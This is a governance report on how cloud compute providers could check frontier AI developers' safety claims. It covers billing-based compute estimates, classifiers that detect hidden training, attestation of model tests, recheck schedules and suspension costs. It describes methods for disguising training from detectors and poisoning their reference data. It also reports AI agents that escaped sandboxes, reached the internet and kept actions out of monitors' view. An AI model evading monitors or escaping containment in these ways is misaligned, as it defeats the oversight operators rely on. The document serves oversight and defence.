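To check a safety condition, a provider can use identity data to match a customer with an entry in a regulator's register. The data also helps the provider notice when one developer books under several names and so could stay below a compute threshold.

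Billing records are the provider's most reliable data because they cover what the provider itself supplied, but they contain information about machines rather than the models the provider needs to know about.

### How much computing a customer used

Compute accounting means estimating how many operations a customer or job has used. A theoretical estimate applies the European Commission's hardware formula to the billed accelerators and hours. An empirical estimate uses measurements from the machines, such as the number of instructions executed or the amount of data moved in and out of memory.

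Suppose a developer rents 40,000 accelerators for 120 days, each with a peak of 10^15 operations per second. The provider could calculate three quite different figures:

- At full speed throughout, the machines would perform 4.1 × 10^26 operations. No real job comes close to this.
- At 35% utilisation, they would perform about 1.5 × 10^26.
- Network records might show that the largest group of machines working together was 30,000 accelerators for 70 days. At 35% utilisation, that job used 6.4 × 10^25.

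The first two figures are above the American threshold of 10^26 and the third is below it. A customer's total is only an upper limit on any one run because the same machines also run experiments and serve users. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* (2026), which explains how the research group estimates frontier developers' computing power, likewise counts research and inference together. A provider that treated the total as a single run might wrongly accuse a developer of crossing the threshold when it had used most of the 120 days of computing to serve chatbot users.

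An upper limit is still useful for ruling customers out. A customer with 2,000 accelerators for the same 120 days could perform at most 2.1 × 10^25 operations, or about twice that with 8-bit numbers. It could not have reached 10^26 on those machines, so the provider does not need to examine its jobs. The limit covers only that provider's machines, and a developer may divide its work among several providers. Seferis and Fist, in *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible*, are fairly optimistic about detecting this kind of division.

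Utilisation has two meanings, which makes it harder to measure. The standard utilisation reading on an Nvidia chip gives the share of time in which the chip was doing any work, but the formula needs the share of peak operations that it achieved. *AI Data Centers Meet Electrical Grids* (2026), a review for power engineers, describes accelerator utilisation in training as often approaching 80%, which is probably closer to the first meaning. Putting 80% into the formula for the 40,000 accelerators gives 3.3 × 10^26 operations, more than double the estimate at 35%. Power consumption is an imperfect substitute because it does not rise in proportion to the work done.

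The provider and the developer may also count different activities. *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting* (2025) treats deciding which activities to count as a central difficulty. A provider's total would include failed experiments and safety tests, which the European Commission leaves out, so a total higher than the developer's would justify asking for an explanation but would not prove that the declaration was false.

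### What kind of job it is

Workload classification means inferring from technical data what kind of job a customer is running. *Open Problems in Technical AI Governance* (2024) listed as an unanswered question whether anyone could reliably separate training, inference and work unrelated to AI. Heim and colleagues outlined how a provider might go about it:

1. List the combinations of accelerators and networks that are large enough for frontier training. Most providers would have few.
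2. Run or simulate known jobs on each combination, and record the measurements.
3. Find the patterns that distinguish the jobs, either by setting limits by hand or by training a machine-learning classifier.
4. Check the identity of each customer using one of those combinations, and ask what it intends to run.
5. Compare the job's measurements with the declaration, and investigate if they disagree or the classifier is unsure.

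During training, thousands of accelerators calculate at the same time, exchange results, and repeat. They run near full power for days or months, with little traffic to the outside world. Inference load rises and falls with the number of users, and requests keep arriving from outside. If a customer declared inference but its 40,000 accelerators ran at a steady load for three weeks with almost no outside traffic, the provider would have good reason to ask what the customer was running.

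#### The 95% result and false alarms

Heim and colleagues cite a promising early result from 2022, when researchers trained classifiers on the MIT Supercloud Dataset, which holds measurements from more than 3,000 accelerator jobs. The classifiers told apart jobs that used ten different model designs with 95% accuracy. Spotting a covered training run is a somewhat different problem. The researchers had also run most of the jobs themselves, on few hardware configurations and with more uniform software and data than real customers use.

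Even if a provider matched that accuracy, most of its alarms would be false because covered training runs are rare. Suppose 10 of the 10,000 jobs it runs in a year are covered runs, and its classifier misses 5% of covered runs and wrongly flags 5% of other jobs. It would flag 9 or 10 of the covered runs and about 500 of the other 9,990 jobs, so only about one flagged job in 50 would be a covered run. A provider that reported every alarm to a regulator would mostly be reporting customers who weren't doing covered runs.

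Filtering jobs by size reduces false alarms much more than improving the classifier does. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) reports a false-positive rate of 3.06%, which would still produce about 300 false alarms among the 10,000 jobs. If only 40 of those jobs are large enough to reach the threshold, including the 10 covered runs, even a 5% error rate produces only one or two false alarms. The provider should therefore do the compute accounting first and use the classifier only to separate large training jobs from other large jobs.

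### Customers who disguise training

Rahman and Tajdari's classifier uses nine readings that Nvidia chips already provide, such as power draw, temperature and memory use, taken once a second. They recorded about 1,400 runs on nine chip models and identified training with 98.2% accuracy. Collecting these readings does not slow the customer's job, whereas a more detailed method they describe makes a job take at least 13 times as long.

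They then tried to defeat the classifier over five rounds, improving it after each one. Their methods included slowing the chips, imitating cryptocurrency mining and hiding training among inference. The most successful attackers knew how the classifier worked and mixed small weight updates into a large amount of inference. The improved classifier caught 43% to 87% of such attempts when it had not seen that method before. It caught at least 99.6% of disguised training that used several accelerators together, which is more relevant to frontier developers. Those tests used at most eight accelerators, and a frontier run uses thousands of times as many, so it is uncertain how well the result carries over.

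Disguising a training run also slows it down. In *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, Gargiulo and Kulp (2026) tested four disguises that cut training speed by 28% to 69%. At those speeds, a 100-day run would take between about 139 and 323 days. A developer racing its rivals would probably rather complete the provider's attestation than accept that delay.

Reinforcement learning may be a larger gap in a provider's ability to detect training than deliberate disguise, because much of it is inference, with the model attempting tasks. The studies here mainly tested ordinary training and fine-tuning, so they are little help in judging whether a provider would recognise a large reinforcement learning run.

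#### Who controls the readings

Rahman and Tajdari distinguish a tenant, who rents machines, from an operator, who owns them. Their results hold only if the readings are genuine. A provider can usually trust readings that it takes itself, but large AI customers often rent whole machines and control all the software on them, so they could send false readings or replay old ones. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) suggests building the classification into the hardware, which would give the provider more confidence that a report came from the chip it describes.

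A meter outside the machine avoids the problem. Gargiulo and Kulp clamped a current probe around the power cables of one Nvidia H200 and distinguished training, inference and other work with 97% accuracy from five-second recordings. Weight updates were especially easy to recognise.

Kimpson (2026), in *Verifying Declared AI Workloads from GPU Supply Current*, used a similar probe but recorded only the power signature of the declared work (inference and idling) and flagged anything that departed from it. The detector needed no examples of training, yet it caught all 188 episodes of training hidden in declared inference, typically within three seconds. This method suits a compute provider well because it starts from the customer's declaration, and the provider has the access to the machines needed to make the recordings.

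The detector also raised one false alarm in 8.8 hours of declared work on a single accelerator. One alarm is too few to estimate a rate reliably, but at that rate 10,000 accelerators would produce about 27,000 false alarms a day. The provider would have to combine readings from many accelerators, which an experiment on one could not test.

A customer could also corrupt the reference recordings that set the detector's alarm threshold. When Kimpson added 90 seconds of training to about 28 minutes of these recordings, the detector stopped catching one form of hidden training altogether. It still caught more than 99% of undisguised training, so a provider who tested it only on undisguised training would have thought it was working.

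For a company that owns its data centre, a regulator could install a meter where power enters the building. During training, power use rises while the accelerators calculate and drops while they exchange results, about once a second. Kimpson, Baker and Graham (2026), in *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power*, looked for this pattern and caught at least 96% of undisguised training at a 1% false-alarm rate. The best disguise varied the amount of work in each cycle and hid training in up to 73% of five-minute recordings, but over a whole day the method still caught at least 87% of runs disguised this way. In small experiments, the disguise required 93% to 267% more computing power to reach the same quality.

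These results come from simulations, because the researchers had no measurements from a real facility. Other equipment with a regular cycle can also set off the detector. Still, the results suggest that an outside inspector might be able to check a company that trains on its own machines without trusting any of the company's software.

More detailed measurements also reveal more of the customer's secrets. Gargiulo and Kulp list earlier experiments in which researchers used physical signals to recover a neural network's design and weights, as well as users' text. A developer would be right to object if a provider that builds competing models collected such signals. The nine basic readings disclose much less and are probably enough for a first check.

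### What these measurements cannot show

A provider could learn from its own data that a customer is probably training a model and roughly how much computing power the training has used, but not whether the developer tested the model, what the tests found, or whether the developer is following its safety framework.

Testing a model mostly means giving it tasks and scoring its answers, which metering data cannot distinguish from ordinary inference. Suppose a developer says that it tested a checkpoint in March, and the provider sees 500 accelerators doing inference for two days that month. That usage would fit a test or a demonstration for investors equally well. It also wouldn't show whether the model passed, because a failed test uses about as much power as a passed one. The data is more informative when it contradicts the developer. If the developer says that it tested the model for three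 weeks on this cluster, but every machine was training throughout that period, the tests took place elsewhere or not at all.

Following a framework involves people as well as machines. The provider might see that a run stopped for a day, but it would not know whether the safety team had stopped it or a cable had failed.

To check such things directly, the provider would need the developer's code, data and records. Providers' terms generally bar staff from looking at customers' data except to keep the service running or comply with the law. Heim and colleagues consider routine access unacceptable. An outside certifier might get access that the provider could not, and confidential computing could offer narrower proof without that access.

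### Proving that a test was run

Confidential computing adds secrecy to remote attestation: the hardware proves which program is running and also hides the code and data from the machine's operator. The protected part of the processor is a trusted execution environment. With one, a developer could prove to a provider that a model had taken a particular test, while the model stayed hidden from the provider and the tester and the questions stayed hidden from the developer. The process would work roughly as follows:

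1. The developer and the tester agree on a program that gives the model the questions and calculates a score. Both read its code.
2. The program starts in the protected environment. The hardware signs a fingerprint of the program, along with a new encryption key.
3. The developer and the tester check the signature. The developer then encrypts the model with that key, the tester encrypts the questions, and both send them in.
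4. The program decrypts them inside the environment, runs the test, and takes a fingerprint of the model.
5. Only the score and the fingerprints come out, with a signature that the provider can check.

The code review matters because a program could be written to leak the model's weights disguised as results. Releasing only a single overall score leaves very little room for this.

*TRUCE* (2024) proposed a similar arrangement, but its purpose was to stop test questions from leaking into developers' training data. Earlier protected environments had too little memory for large models. According to *TRUCE*, accelerators with a confidential mode solve this problem. *Attestable Audits* (2025) describes a protocol in more detail. Its environment first makes a compressed copy of the model, with weights at lower precision, and takes fingerprints of both versions. The developer can then release the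 full model and show that the tested copy came from it. However, the environment tests only the copy, and the full model may do better or worse.

Companies have started to use the same technology to serve models. *Making AI-Assisted Grant Evaluation Auditable without Exposing the Model* (2026) describes a Microsoft service that runs a language model in a protected environment and publishes which versions of the model and its instructions it has approved. The paper also cites Anthropic's design for confidential inference and concludes that the approach is becoming practical.

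The slowdown is modest for inference. A benchmark that Jianwei Zhu and colleagues published in 2024 put it below 7% for most typical requests to a language model on an Nvidia H100, and close to zero for large models. Most of the delay came from encrypting data sent between the main processor and the accelerator. Testing a finished model is inference, so the slowdown should be about the same. Training across thousands of machines moves far more data between them and would probably slow down more.

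#### What the proof leaves out

These environments protect much better against software attacks than against someone with physical access to the machine, which the provider has. In October 2025 researchers published TEE.fail, an attack that used cheap equipment attached to a server's memory to extract secret keys from Intel and AMD processors. An attacker with such keys can forge the signature that the scheme relies on. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's June 2025 brief, *Verification of Frontier AI*, also warns that the protection is unlikely to withstand every state. It may be adequate for a check between a commercial developer and a commercial provider, particularly if the test runs on hardware that neither of them owns.

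The proof also covers only one test of one set of weights. A developer might run a test ten times with different settings and submit only the most reassuring score. The tester can prevent this by counting the runs, because it has to supply the encrypted questions for each one. Further training changes the weights, and therefore the fingerprint, so the proof does not cover later versions of the model. A provider about to host reinforcement learning could ask for a fresh test of the starting checkpoint, but it would also need proof that the developer had loaded the same checkpoint for training. Before pre-training, the proof can only cover an earlier model.

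The proof also does not show that the test was good, because the signature would be valid even if the questions were too easy or the model had recognised the test.

Proving facts about training itself is further off. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* mentions a "training transcript", a set of weights saved at different points in a run that an inspector could examine afterwards. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports that expert views on verification hardware that rival states could rely on range from thinking it would take two years and tens of millions of dollars to thinking it is impossible.

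### Logs of every job

More simply, the developer could keep a record of every job and let somebody audit it. *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation* (Dean and Larsen, 2026) proposes this as a way to verify an industry slowdown in which companies would move computing power away from research that makes models more capable. Each company would log every job's accelerator-hours, chip type, time and who started it. Research jobs would also list their code and datasets, and inference jobs would list the model used.

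The company would convert hours on different chips into a common unit, sort the jobs by whether they improve capabilities, and estimate how much hardware sat idle. It would publish the totals, perhaps every two weeks, with descriptions of about 30 projects chosen at random from those it classed as not improving capabilities. A third-party auditor would check the result. Dean and Larsen would start by making this disclosure part of the company's framework under California's SB 53, then move it somewhere with heavier penalties for false statements, such as financial filings.

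A compute provider could make such logs considerably harder to falsify, because it knows how many accelerator-hours the cluster provided. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators provides 33.6 million accelerator-hours in two weeks. If the log accounts for 30 million and lists another million as idle, 2.6 million are missing, and the developer has to explain them. The provider can also use power readings to check whether the machines listed as idle were in fact idle.

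Matching totals would not reveal a mislabelled job, such as a training run logged as customer service. The random sample helps somewhat. If 5% of the computing power that a company classed as harmless was really used for capabilities work, a sample of 30 projects drawn in proportion to their computing power would include at least one mislabelled project 79% of the time. If the share was 1%, the chance would be only 26%. The auditor would still have to recognise that the project was mislabelled.

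Dean and Larsen argue that additional measures could limit the error to about 6%, even if companies tried hard to cheat. This is their own estimate for a proposed scheme, not a measurement. If it means 6% of a company's total computing power, a developer with 500,000 accelerators could hide the use of 30,000, enough to reach 10^26 operations in about 110 days at 35% utilisation. A developer with 50,000 accelerators could hide the use of 3,000, which would take three years to complete a run of that size.

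## Repeating the checks during a training run

A job log stays current because the developer adds to it during training. Most other evidence a provider could ask for describes a single date, and training may continue for months afterwards. A provider that checks only at the start therefore relies on increasingly old evidence as the model becomes more capable.

### How a true statement goes out of date

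The fictional developer that signed the June 2027 attestation planned to use 2 × 10^26 operations, which 100,000 accelerators would perform in about 66 days at 35% utilisation. Every statement in the attestation could be true on the first day, and several could be false by August even if nobody lied. Managers might extend the run to 3 × 10^26 operations after good early results, which would add 33 days. Engineers might connect a new software service to the cluster, so that the sandbox in use is no longer the one that testers attacked in May. One of the three people who could stop the run might take another job.

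Frameworks also change quickly. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) went from version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, to version 3.4 by 8 July. Judging by the numbering, that is four revisions in 134 days, so a 90-day run would typically span two or three. Revisions don't always weaken a policy. Version 3.2 gave the company's Long-Term Benefit Trust the power to approve its choice of outside reviewers, according to Anthropic's change log. But a provider that had read version 3.0 in March would no longer have known which rules the developer was following.

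The model changes most during a training run. At the start, the developer can only forecast its abilities. A month later, experts can test a checkpoint, which gives better evidence than a forecast. The testers would probably need to fine-tune the checkpoint briefly first, because a model fresh from pre-training follows instructions poorly and may seem less capable than it is.

### Checking by date, by compute and by event

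The EU, AI developers and other industries already use several kinds of schedule for repeating checks, often in combination. The developers' rules below come from METR's December 2025 comparison, except for Anthropic's current policy, which is described in *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, an analysis by the research group GovAI.

| Scheme | By date | By compute or capability | By event |
|---|---|---|---|
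| EU Code of Practice | Framework review every 12 months after release; report on the most capable models every 6 months | Light tests at points the developer chooses, such as amounts of training compute | Review after serious incidents, near misses or material changes |
| Anthropic, version 2.2 (now replaced) | After six months of accumulated fine-tuning and similar improvements | Fourfold rise in "effective compute" | At the discretion of a named officer |
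| Anthropic, since February 2026 | Risk Report every 3 to 6 months | | |
| Naver | Every quarter, as a goal | Sixfold rise in performance | |
| Google DeepMind | | Meaningful new abilities or a material rise in performance | May test when pre-training or post-training ends |
| ISO/IEC 27001 certificate | Audit every year, renewal every three years | | |
| Payment card standard (PCI DSS) | Assessment every year, outside scan every three months | | New scan after a significant change |

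Dates are the easiest trigger to administer because neither side can dispute them, but they take no account of what the developer is doing. The European Commission's *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* (2025), which developers can sign to show that they comply with the AI Act, counts its 12 months from the day a model goes on the market, so they do not start until a developer's first release. The Act allows two weeks to notify the Commission, and the Code allows up to four more for the developer to confirm its framework. A new developer could therefore be six weeks into a run before its framework was final, by which time the 100,000 accelerators would have performed almost 1.3 × 10^26 operations.

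A provider could tie the checks to training progress by asking for fresh evidence at 10^25 operations and again each time the total doubled. On the same cluster, the checks would fall on about days 3, 7, 13, 26 and 53. A cluster a third of the size would take three times as long to reach each point, so the provider would never be retesting a model that had barely changed. Doubling makes sense because abilities tend to depend on the multiple by which compute has grown. The provider can estimate the total from its own billing records.

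A provider can't fully check a trigger based on effective compute, such as Anthropic's older one, because it sees only the number of operations. Effective compute includes improvements in algorithms as well as chips, so a model trained with twice the operations and a method twice as efficient would reach the fourfold mark. To catch gains in efficiency, the developer has to test the model or record its perplexity, and then report the results.

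Some changes warrant repeating the checks before the next scheduled date or threshold. The Code's reasons for an early review include a serious incident involving a similar model, even at another company, and safeguards becoming materially less effective. A provider's contract could also list a changed training plan, a new route out of the sandbox, a new framework version and the departure of anyone named in the attestation.

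A check triggered by an event depends on somebody noticing the event and recognising what it means. The Code gives signatories five days to report a serious cybersecurity breach, two days for severe disruption of critical infrastructure, and 10 days for a death. Each period starts when the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement. OpenAI discovered the attack on Hugging Face on 19 July 2026, so a five-day limit would have expired on 24 July, 11 days after the attack ended. Regular checks can find events that the developer has missed.

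The standard behind the checks can also become outdated. In a statement on the Future of Life Institute's *Safety & Security Chapter*, a web edition of the Code, the experts who led the drafting recommend reviewing the Code about every two years, with emergency updates in rare cases. A contract that refers to the Code should therefore specify whether the latest version applies or the one in force when the parties signed.

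### How long a lapse lasts before a check

If checks happen every T days and always detect lapses, they will find a lapse that begins at a random time T/2 days later on average. If a run of R days is shorter than T and starts at a random point in the schedule, the chance that it contains a check is R/T. The table applies these formulas to a 90-day run. The last column assumes a lapse at a random moment during the run.

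| Interval | Average time to find a lapse | Chance that the run contains a check | Chance of finding the lapse before the run ends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly | 6 months | 25% | 12% |
| Every six months | 3 months | 49% | 25% |
| Quarterly | 6 to 7 weeks | 99% | 49% |
| Monthly | 15 days | 100% | 83% |
| Weekly | 3 to 4 days | 100% | 96% |

SB 1047's first version would have required operators to check their customers' details yearly, but a yearly check would usually miss the run completely. A quarterly check would nearly always fall within the run, but half the time it would come before the lapse. Faster clusters shorten runs, which makes them easier to miss. A cluster of 100,000 accelerators needs only 33 days to reach 10^26 operations, and a quarterly check would miss about 64% of runs that short.

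Real checks also miss things. If checks run every T days and each has a chance p of finding a lapse, the average time to find it becomes T × (1/p − 1/2). A quick monthly check that catches half of all lapses finds them after 45 days on average, while a perfect yearly audit takes about four times as long. This favours frequent, quick checks, but only for lapses they can detect, which excludes hidden flaws like the gap in OpenAI's network filter.

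A developer that knows the date of a check can also prepare for it, or start a run the day after. Heim and colleagues complained in 2024 that neither the American executive order nor the EU's AI Act had a practical system of spot checks. A developer cannot predict completely random checks, but if they come every 30 days on average, the average delay rises from 15 days to 30, because they sometimes bunch together and leave long gaps. Choosing one random day in each 30-day period is a good compromise, because the average delay is 17.5 days and the developer cannot prepare for a known date.

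A sensible schedule for a large run would combine these. The developer could sign a short list of changes every two weeks, and an outside expert could test the latest checkpoint each time compute doubled. The developer would report incidents and changes of plan within a few days, and the provider would pick one random day a month to ask for evidence behind a single statement. The yearly audit would still be useful for things that change slowly, such as how the company vets its staff.

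### Compliance between yearly assessments

Card companies such as Visa and Mastercard require businesses that handle card numbers to follow a common security standard, PCI DSS, which covers areas including encryption, access and testing. Large merchants have an assessment every year. Verizon, whose consultants carry out many of these assessments, has published the share of organisations that were fully compliant when assessors examined them again, before they fixed any problems. Most of these organisations had passed the year before.

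The share was 55.4% in 2016, 52.5% in 2017, 36.7% in 2018, 27.9% in 2019 and 43.4% in 2020. From 2018 to 2020, more than half the organisations no longer met every requirement they had met at their last successful assessment. Companies tended to do worst on the requirement to keep testing their own security, which takes repeated work rather than a single purchase.

These figures overstate the danger in one respect, because a company that fails one control out of several hundred, even a minor one, is no longer fully compliant. Verizon's sample also changed from year to year, so the fall to 2019 and the recovery in 2020 may partly reflect different companies. Verizon also reported that none of the companies whose card breaches it investigated between 2010 and 2016 was fully compliant when the breach occurred. That fits the idea that lapses matter, but investigators search harder after a breach,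 and a search that thorough would probably find a missing control at many companies that had never been breached.

As a rough estimate, 14% of companies would lapse during a 90-day training run at the 2016 rate, and 27% at the 2019 rate, assuming that lapses happen steadily and nobody repairs them before the next assessment. AI developers might do better than shops and hotels because they have more security staff. But they also change their systems far more often, and each change could cause a lapse.

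### What a day's suspension costs

Finding a lapse achieves little if the provider's only response is one it will never use. At the rental price used earlier, each idle day costs a developer with 100,000 accelerators $4.3 million. A week's suspension would cost about $30 million, or 8% of the rent for a 90-day run. The developer may lose more from the delay than from the idle machines. If the finished model would earn an extra $10 million a day, each day of suspension costs $14.3 million in total, though the developer may recover some of that loss by using the machines for other work.

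Stopping a run loses little of the completed training. If the developer saves a checkpoint every three hours, a stop without warning loses an hour and a half of work on average, worth about $270,000. With notice, engineers can save a checkpoint first and lose almost nothing. Reloading the model and testing the machines might take another few hours.

Large training runs already stop often. Meta reported 466 interruptions, almost nine a day, in 54 days of pre-training its largest Llama 3 model on about 16,000 accelerators. Hardware faults caused most of them, yet effective training time stayed above 90%. Engineers therefore know how to stop and resume a run, and the expense of suspending one depends on how long the suspension lasts.

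Checkpoints also weaken the sanction, because a developer with a second provider can copy its latest checkpoint there and continue. Sending ten terabytes at 10 gigabits per second takes a little over two hours, so finding enough free accelerators elsewhere is harder than moving the checkpoint. Withholding the checkpoint would be hard to justify, since the developer owns it and may need it to investigate what went wrong. A suspension is therefore more effective if the provider reports it to a regulator and other providers' contracts require developers to disclose it.

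### Responses short of a cut-off

A contract could list several responses to a late document, including the reduced capacity that Heim and colleagues suggest, so that the provider can act without putting a $400 million run at risk.

| Response | When a provider might use it | Cost to a developer with 100,000 accelerators |
|---|---|---|
| Query, with an answer due in five working days | A document is late, or billing data doesn't match the plan | Staff time |
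| Cure period of 14 days, while the run continues | The developer missed a test or let a certificate expire | The overdue work |
| Reduced capacity, for example a quarter of the machines | The cure period ends and the problem remains | About $1.1 million a day in idle rent |
| Suspension or cut-off | A materially false statement, or a danger the developer has not contained | $4.3 million a day, plus delay |

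Losing a quarter of the machines with 60 days of training left would extend the remaining time to about 80 days. The developer would need notice, because a pre-training job spread over the whole cluster has to restart from a checkpoint to run on fewer machines. For problems with a model's containment, a better intermediate step is to block the cluster's outside network connections, which the provider often controls. That would keep a model from reaching other companies' systems while training continues, provided the run needs no internet access. In an emergency, the provider should block the connections at once.

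Cure periods can make developers careless. If a developer can always fix a lapse within 14 days of discovery at no extra cost, it gains nothing by doing the work on time, and it saves money by waiting whenever the check misses the lapse. The contract could allow one cure period per year for each kind of lapse and let the provider reduce capacity immediately if that kind of lapse happens again. A developer that reports its own lapse should get more generous treatment than one whose lapse the provider finds, since the provider depends on developers to report most of what happens.

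### OpenAI's pauses in August and September 2026

OpenAI stopped large runs twice in three months and resumed both times. After the Hugging Face attack, it immediately halted research-cluster workloads in which frontier models could run code or use tools with internet access, then examined each one to decide whether it could safely resume. *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (18 August 2026) also describes a two-week pause in reinforcement learning for OpenAI's latest models intended for release, while smaller training jobs continued. OpenAI wrote that its new security standards had "incurred great cost and delays to frontier research", but gave no amount. Renting the illustrative cluster for fourteen idle days would cost $60 million.

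OpenAI's largest planned reinforcement learning run stayed on hold until 28 August. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), the company restarted it after putting new safety and security requirements in place, and kept some smaller experimental runs on hold. In the same post, published four days after the restart, OpenAI announced that it would soon release Astra, so the delay was evidently not ruinous.

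The September pause followed the network-filter incident. NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Pauses Training, Tool-Use Of Top AI Models* reports that OpenAI meant the pause to last until it had confirmed its repair and done more red-teaming (attacking its own system to find weaknesses). The Tribune's *OpenAI resumes frontier AI model training after 11-day pause over security concerns* reports that OpenAI set teams of AI agents to break out of its research environments, and that the agents escaped sandboxes, moved between systems and reached the live internet. The company repaired the flaws and resumed training on 1 October, but *OpenAI takes big step after agent bypasses internet restrictions* (2026) reports that it would not continue training the model involved in the incident.

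Anthropic also stopped training unreleased models for several weeks after two incidents reported in late July, according to *Anthropic pauses some AI training following rogue agent hacks* (Nolan, 2026). So developers can stop frontier training for days or weeks and then resume it. But these developers chose to stop after embarrassing incidents, and a stop imposed by a compute provider would differ in several ways.

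OpenAI could choose what to stop because it knew which jobs ran code and which used the internet, and it moved safety and alignment work to the new environments first. A provider sees machines and network traffic. Unless the developer had told it in advance which machines did which work, it might have to suspend the whole cluster, which would stop the safety tests along with the training.

OpenAI could also decide for itself when its repairs were good enough. OpenAI and the provider would need to agree on a rule for this before any suspension, or they would argue while rent accrued. The October restart shows how hard that rule would be to apply. OpenAI's red-teaming found no route to the internet that agents could "trivially exploit" while hiding from its monitors, which does not rule out routes that take more effort. The research groups METR and Redwood Research had found an exploit that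 agents could have used to keep hundreds of actions from being monitored. The Straits Times' *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul* (2026) reports that OpenAI told both groups it had patched every vulnerability affecting its production safeguards, but that they had not verified the fixes. A provider would have had to accept OpenAI's word or wait for somebody to test the repairs.

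A provider's power to suspend may also make developers less candid. OpenAI chose to publish an account of the September incident within days, despite the downsides for the company. If such an account allowed a provider to switch off the cluster, some managers would be tempted to describe an escape as a minor fault or discourage staff from recording it. A contract can reduce this temptation by allowing suspension only for incidents that the developer conceals or cannot control, and not for those it reports promptly and contains.

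The developer's own monitoring will always be faster than a provider's checks. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes of its system detecting worrying behaviour, and estimates that monitoring takes roughly 20% as much compute as the model activity it covers. That is enough compute that a developer might be tempted to reduce monitoring when a deadline approaches. In *Pacing our model development*, OpenAI asks California to amend SB 53 to require monitoring for serious incidents during training and evaluation. With or without that amendment, a provider could ask every two weeks what share of the run the monitors had covered and how long staff had taken to answer each alert.

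## Evidence on whether unverified self-declarations change behaviour

A provider that asks every two weeks how much of a run the monitors covered will usually have no evidence except the developer's answer. Chemical makers, website operators, taxpayers and defence contractors have made declarations that nobody verified in advance, and researchers and regulators have since checked some of them against the facts.

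### When a false declaration pays

Economists who study deterrence start with a company that cares only about money. Such a company makes a false declaration when

G > p × F

Lying on a self-declaration is profitable on average if the gain exceeds the penalty multiplied by the chance of detection. Suppose a developer gains $10 million by skipping some tests and starting on time, and the penalty for a false statement is $100 million. Lying is then profitable on average if the chance of detection is below 10%, or below 9.1% if the developer also loses the $10 million when caught.

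The table keeps the gain at $10 million and varies the penalty, using amounts from earlier sections.

| Penalty | Chance of detection needed to deter the lie |
|---|---|
| $1 million, the most that California's SB 53 allows per violation | No chance is high enough |
| $3 million, New York's maximum for a later violation | No chance is high enough |
| $60 million, two weeks' rent for 100,000 idle accelerators | 17% |
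| $100 million | 10% |
| $390 million, the rent for a whole 90-day run | 2.6% |

The chance of detection should be measured as the chance that the company pays a penalty. Somebody has to notice the lie and report it, and somebody with authority has to take up the case and win it. If each of those four steps has a 50% chance, the company pays only 6% of the time. Repeating a false declaration raises the risk. If each false statement has an independent 2% chance of exposure, six fortnightly statements during a run have a combined 11% chance. A named signatory also has different incentives from the company. An executive who would earn a $100,000 bonus for an on-time start, and lose $5 million in future pay and legal costs if exposed, has reason to refuse to sign a false declaration once the chance of exposure passes 2%.

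The formula leaves out conscience and reputation, which probably make most companies more truthful than it predicts. It also covers only deliberate lies. In September 2026 OpenAI seems to have believed that its model could not reach the live internet, so there was apparently no lie for a penalty to deter. A large penalty might still have given the company more reason to test the claim.

### The chemical industry's Responsible Care programme

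The best-studied case is Responsible Care, a programme that the main American chemical trade association made a condition of membership in 1989. It followed a 1984 leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, that killed thousands of people and led the public to blame the whole chemical industry. The programme's codes contained more than 100 management practices. Every year each company assessed its own progress and its chief executive signed the result, with no outside check.

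The codes required companies to have programmes for reducing waste, but each company chose its own target. One of the association's board members called the approach a "velvet glove, but no iron fist". The association could expel a company that ignored the codes, but by 2000 it had never done so.

In *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), King and Lenox tested whether members improved faster than non-members. They used the emissions reports that larger factories must file with the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA), covering 3,606 facilities belonging to about 1,500 firms from 1987 to 1996. They weighted each chemical by its toxicity, predicted each facility's emissions from its size and products, and measured how far its actual emissions were above or below the prediction.

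In King and Lenox's main analysis, members of the programme improved more slowly than non-members. Non-members sped up after 1990, while members kept to their earlier pace. The gap lost its statistical significance when King and Lenox controlled for fixed differences between firms, so the safer conclusion is that the programme had no visible benefit. The industry as a whole cut its toxicity-weighted emissions by nearly half over the period, which a trade association could easily have presented as a success for the programme. Companies that polluted more than others in their sector were more likely to be members. King and Lenox suggest that membership worked as a "smoke screen", because it made good and bad companies look alike to outsiders and gave members something to cite after an accident.

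Companies chose whether to join the programme, which could have biased King and Lenox's results. If the companies that joined were those that found pollution hardest to cut, comparing them with non-members would make the programme look worse than it was. Gamper-Rabindran and Finger (2013), in *Does industry self-regulation reduce pollution?*, studied a larger sample of 3,278 plants owned by 1,759 firms from 1988 to 2001. They tried to remove this bias by using factors that made a company likelier to join but did not directly affect the plant being studied. For example, political pressure over a plant in New Jersey might persuade a company to join, but it should not directly change emissions from the company's plant in Louisiana.

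They found that membership raised a plant's toxicity-weighted pollution by 15.9% relative to comparable plants outside the programme. Pollution across the sample was falling by 4% a year, so the increase offset more than three years of decline. The exact figure should be treated with some caution, because Gamper-Rabindran and Finger's working paper, *Does Self-Regulation Reduce Pollution?*, which used fewer plants and measured pollution per employee, found no reduction on average and an increase only in some versions of the analysis. None of these studies found that an annual signature from the chief executive made the typical plant cleaner.

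The same programme seems to have done better on accidents. Finger and Gamper-Rabindran (2013), in *Testing the effects of self-regulation on industrial accidents*, applied a similar method to 2,963 plants over the same years and found that members had fewer accidents. A plausible explanation is that an explosion destroys the company's own plant and kills its own workers, whereas neighbours bear most of the harm from pollution. Advice and shared practices may be enough where a company already wants the result. A developer likewise has its own reasons to stop rivals from stealing its weights, but weaker reasons to prevent users from harming strangers with the finished model.

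The association eventually gave up relying on signatures. *Third Party Certification and Self-Regulation* dates the requirement for independent certification of every member to 2005.

### Privacy promises and website seals

From 2000, the Safe Harbor arrangement let American companies receive Europeans' personal data if they promised to follow seven privacy principles. Companies certified themselves to the US Department of Commerce every year, and the department published a list of those that had. If a compute provider took a developer's word that it was registered, the provider would be relying on a similar self-certification.

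Galexia's *The US Safe Harbor* (2008), a review by an Australian consultancy, checked every entry on the list in October 2008 against one of the seven principles, the one on enforcement and complaints. The numbers fell quickly:

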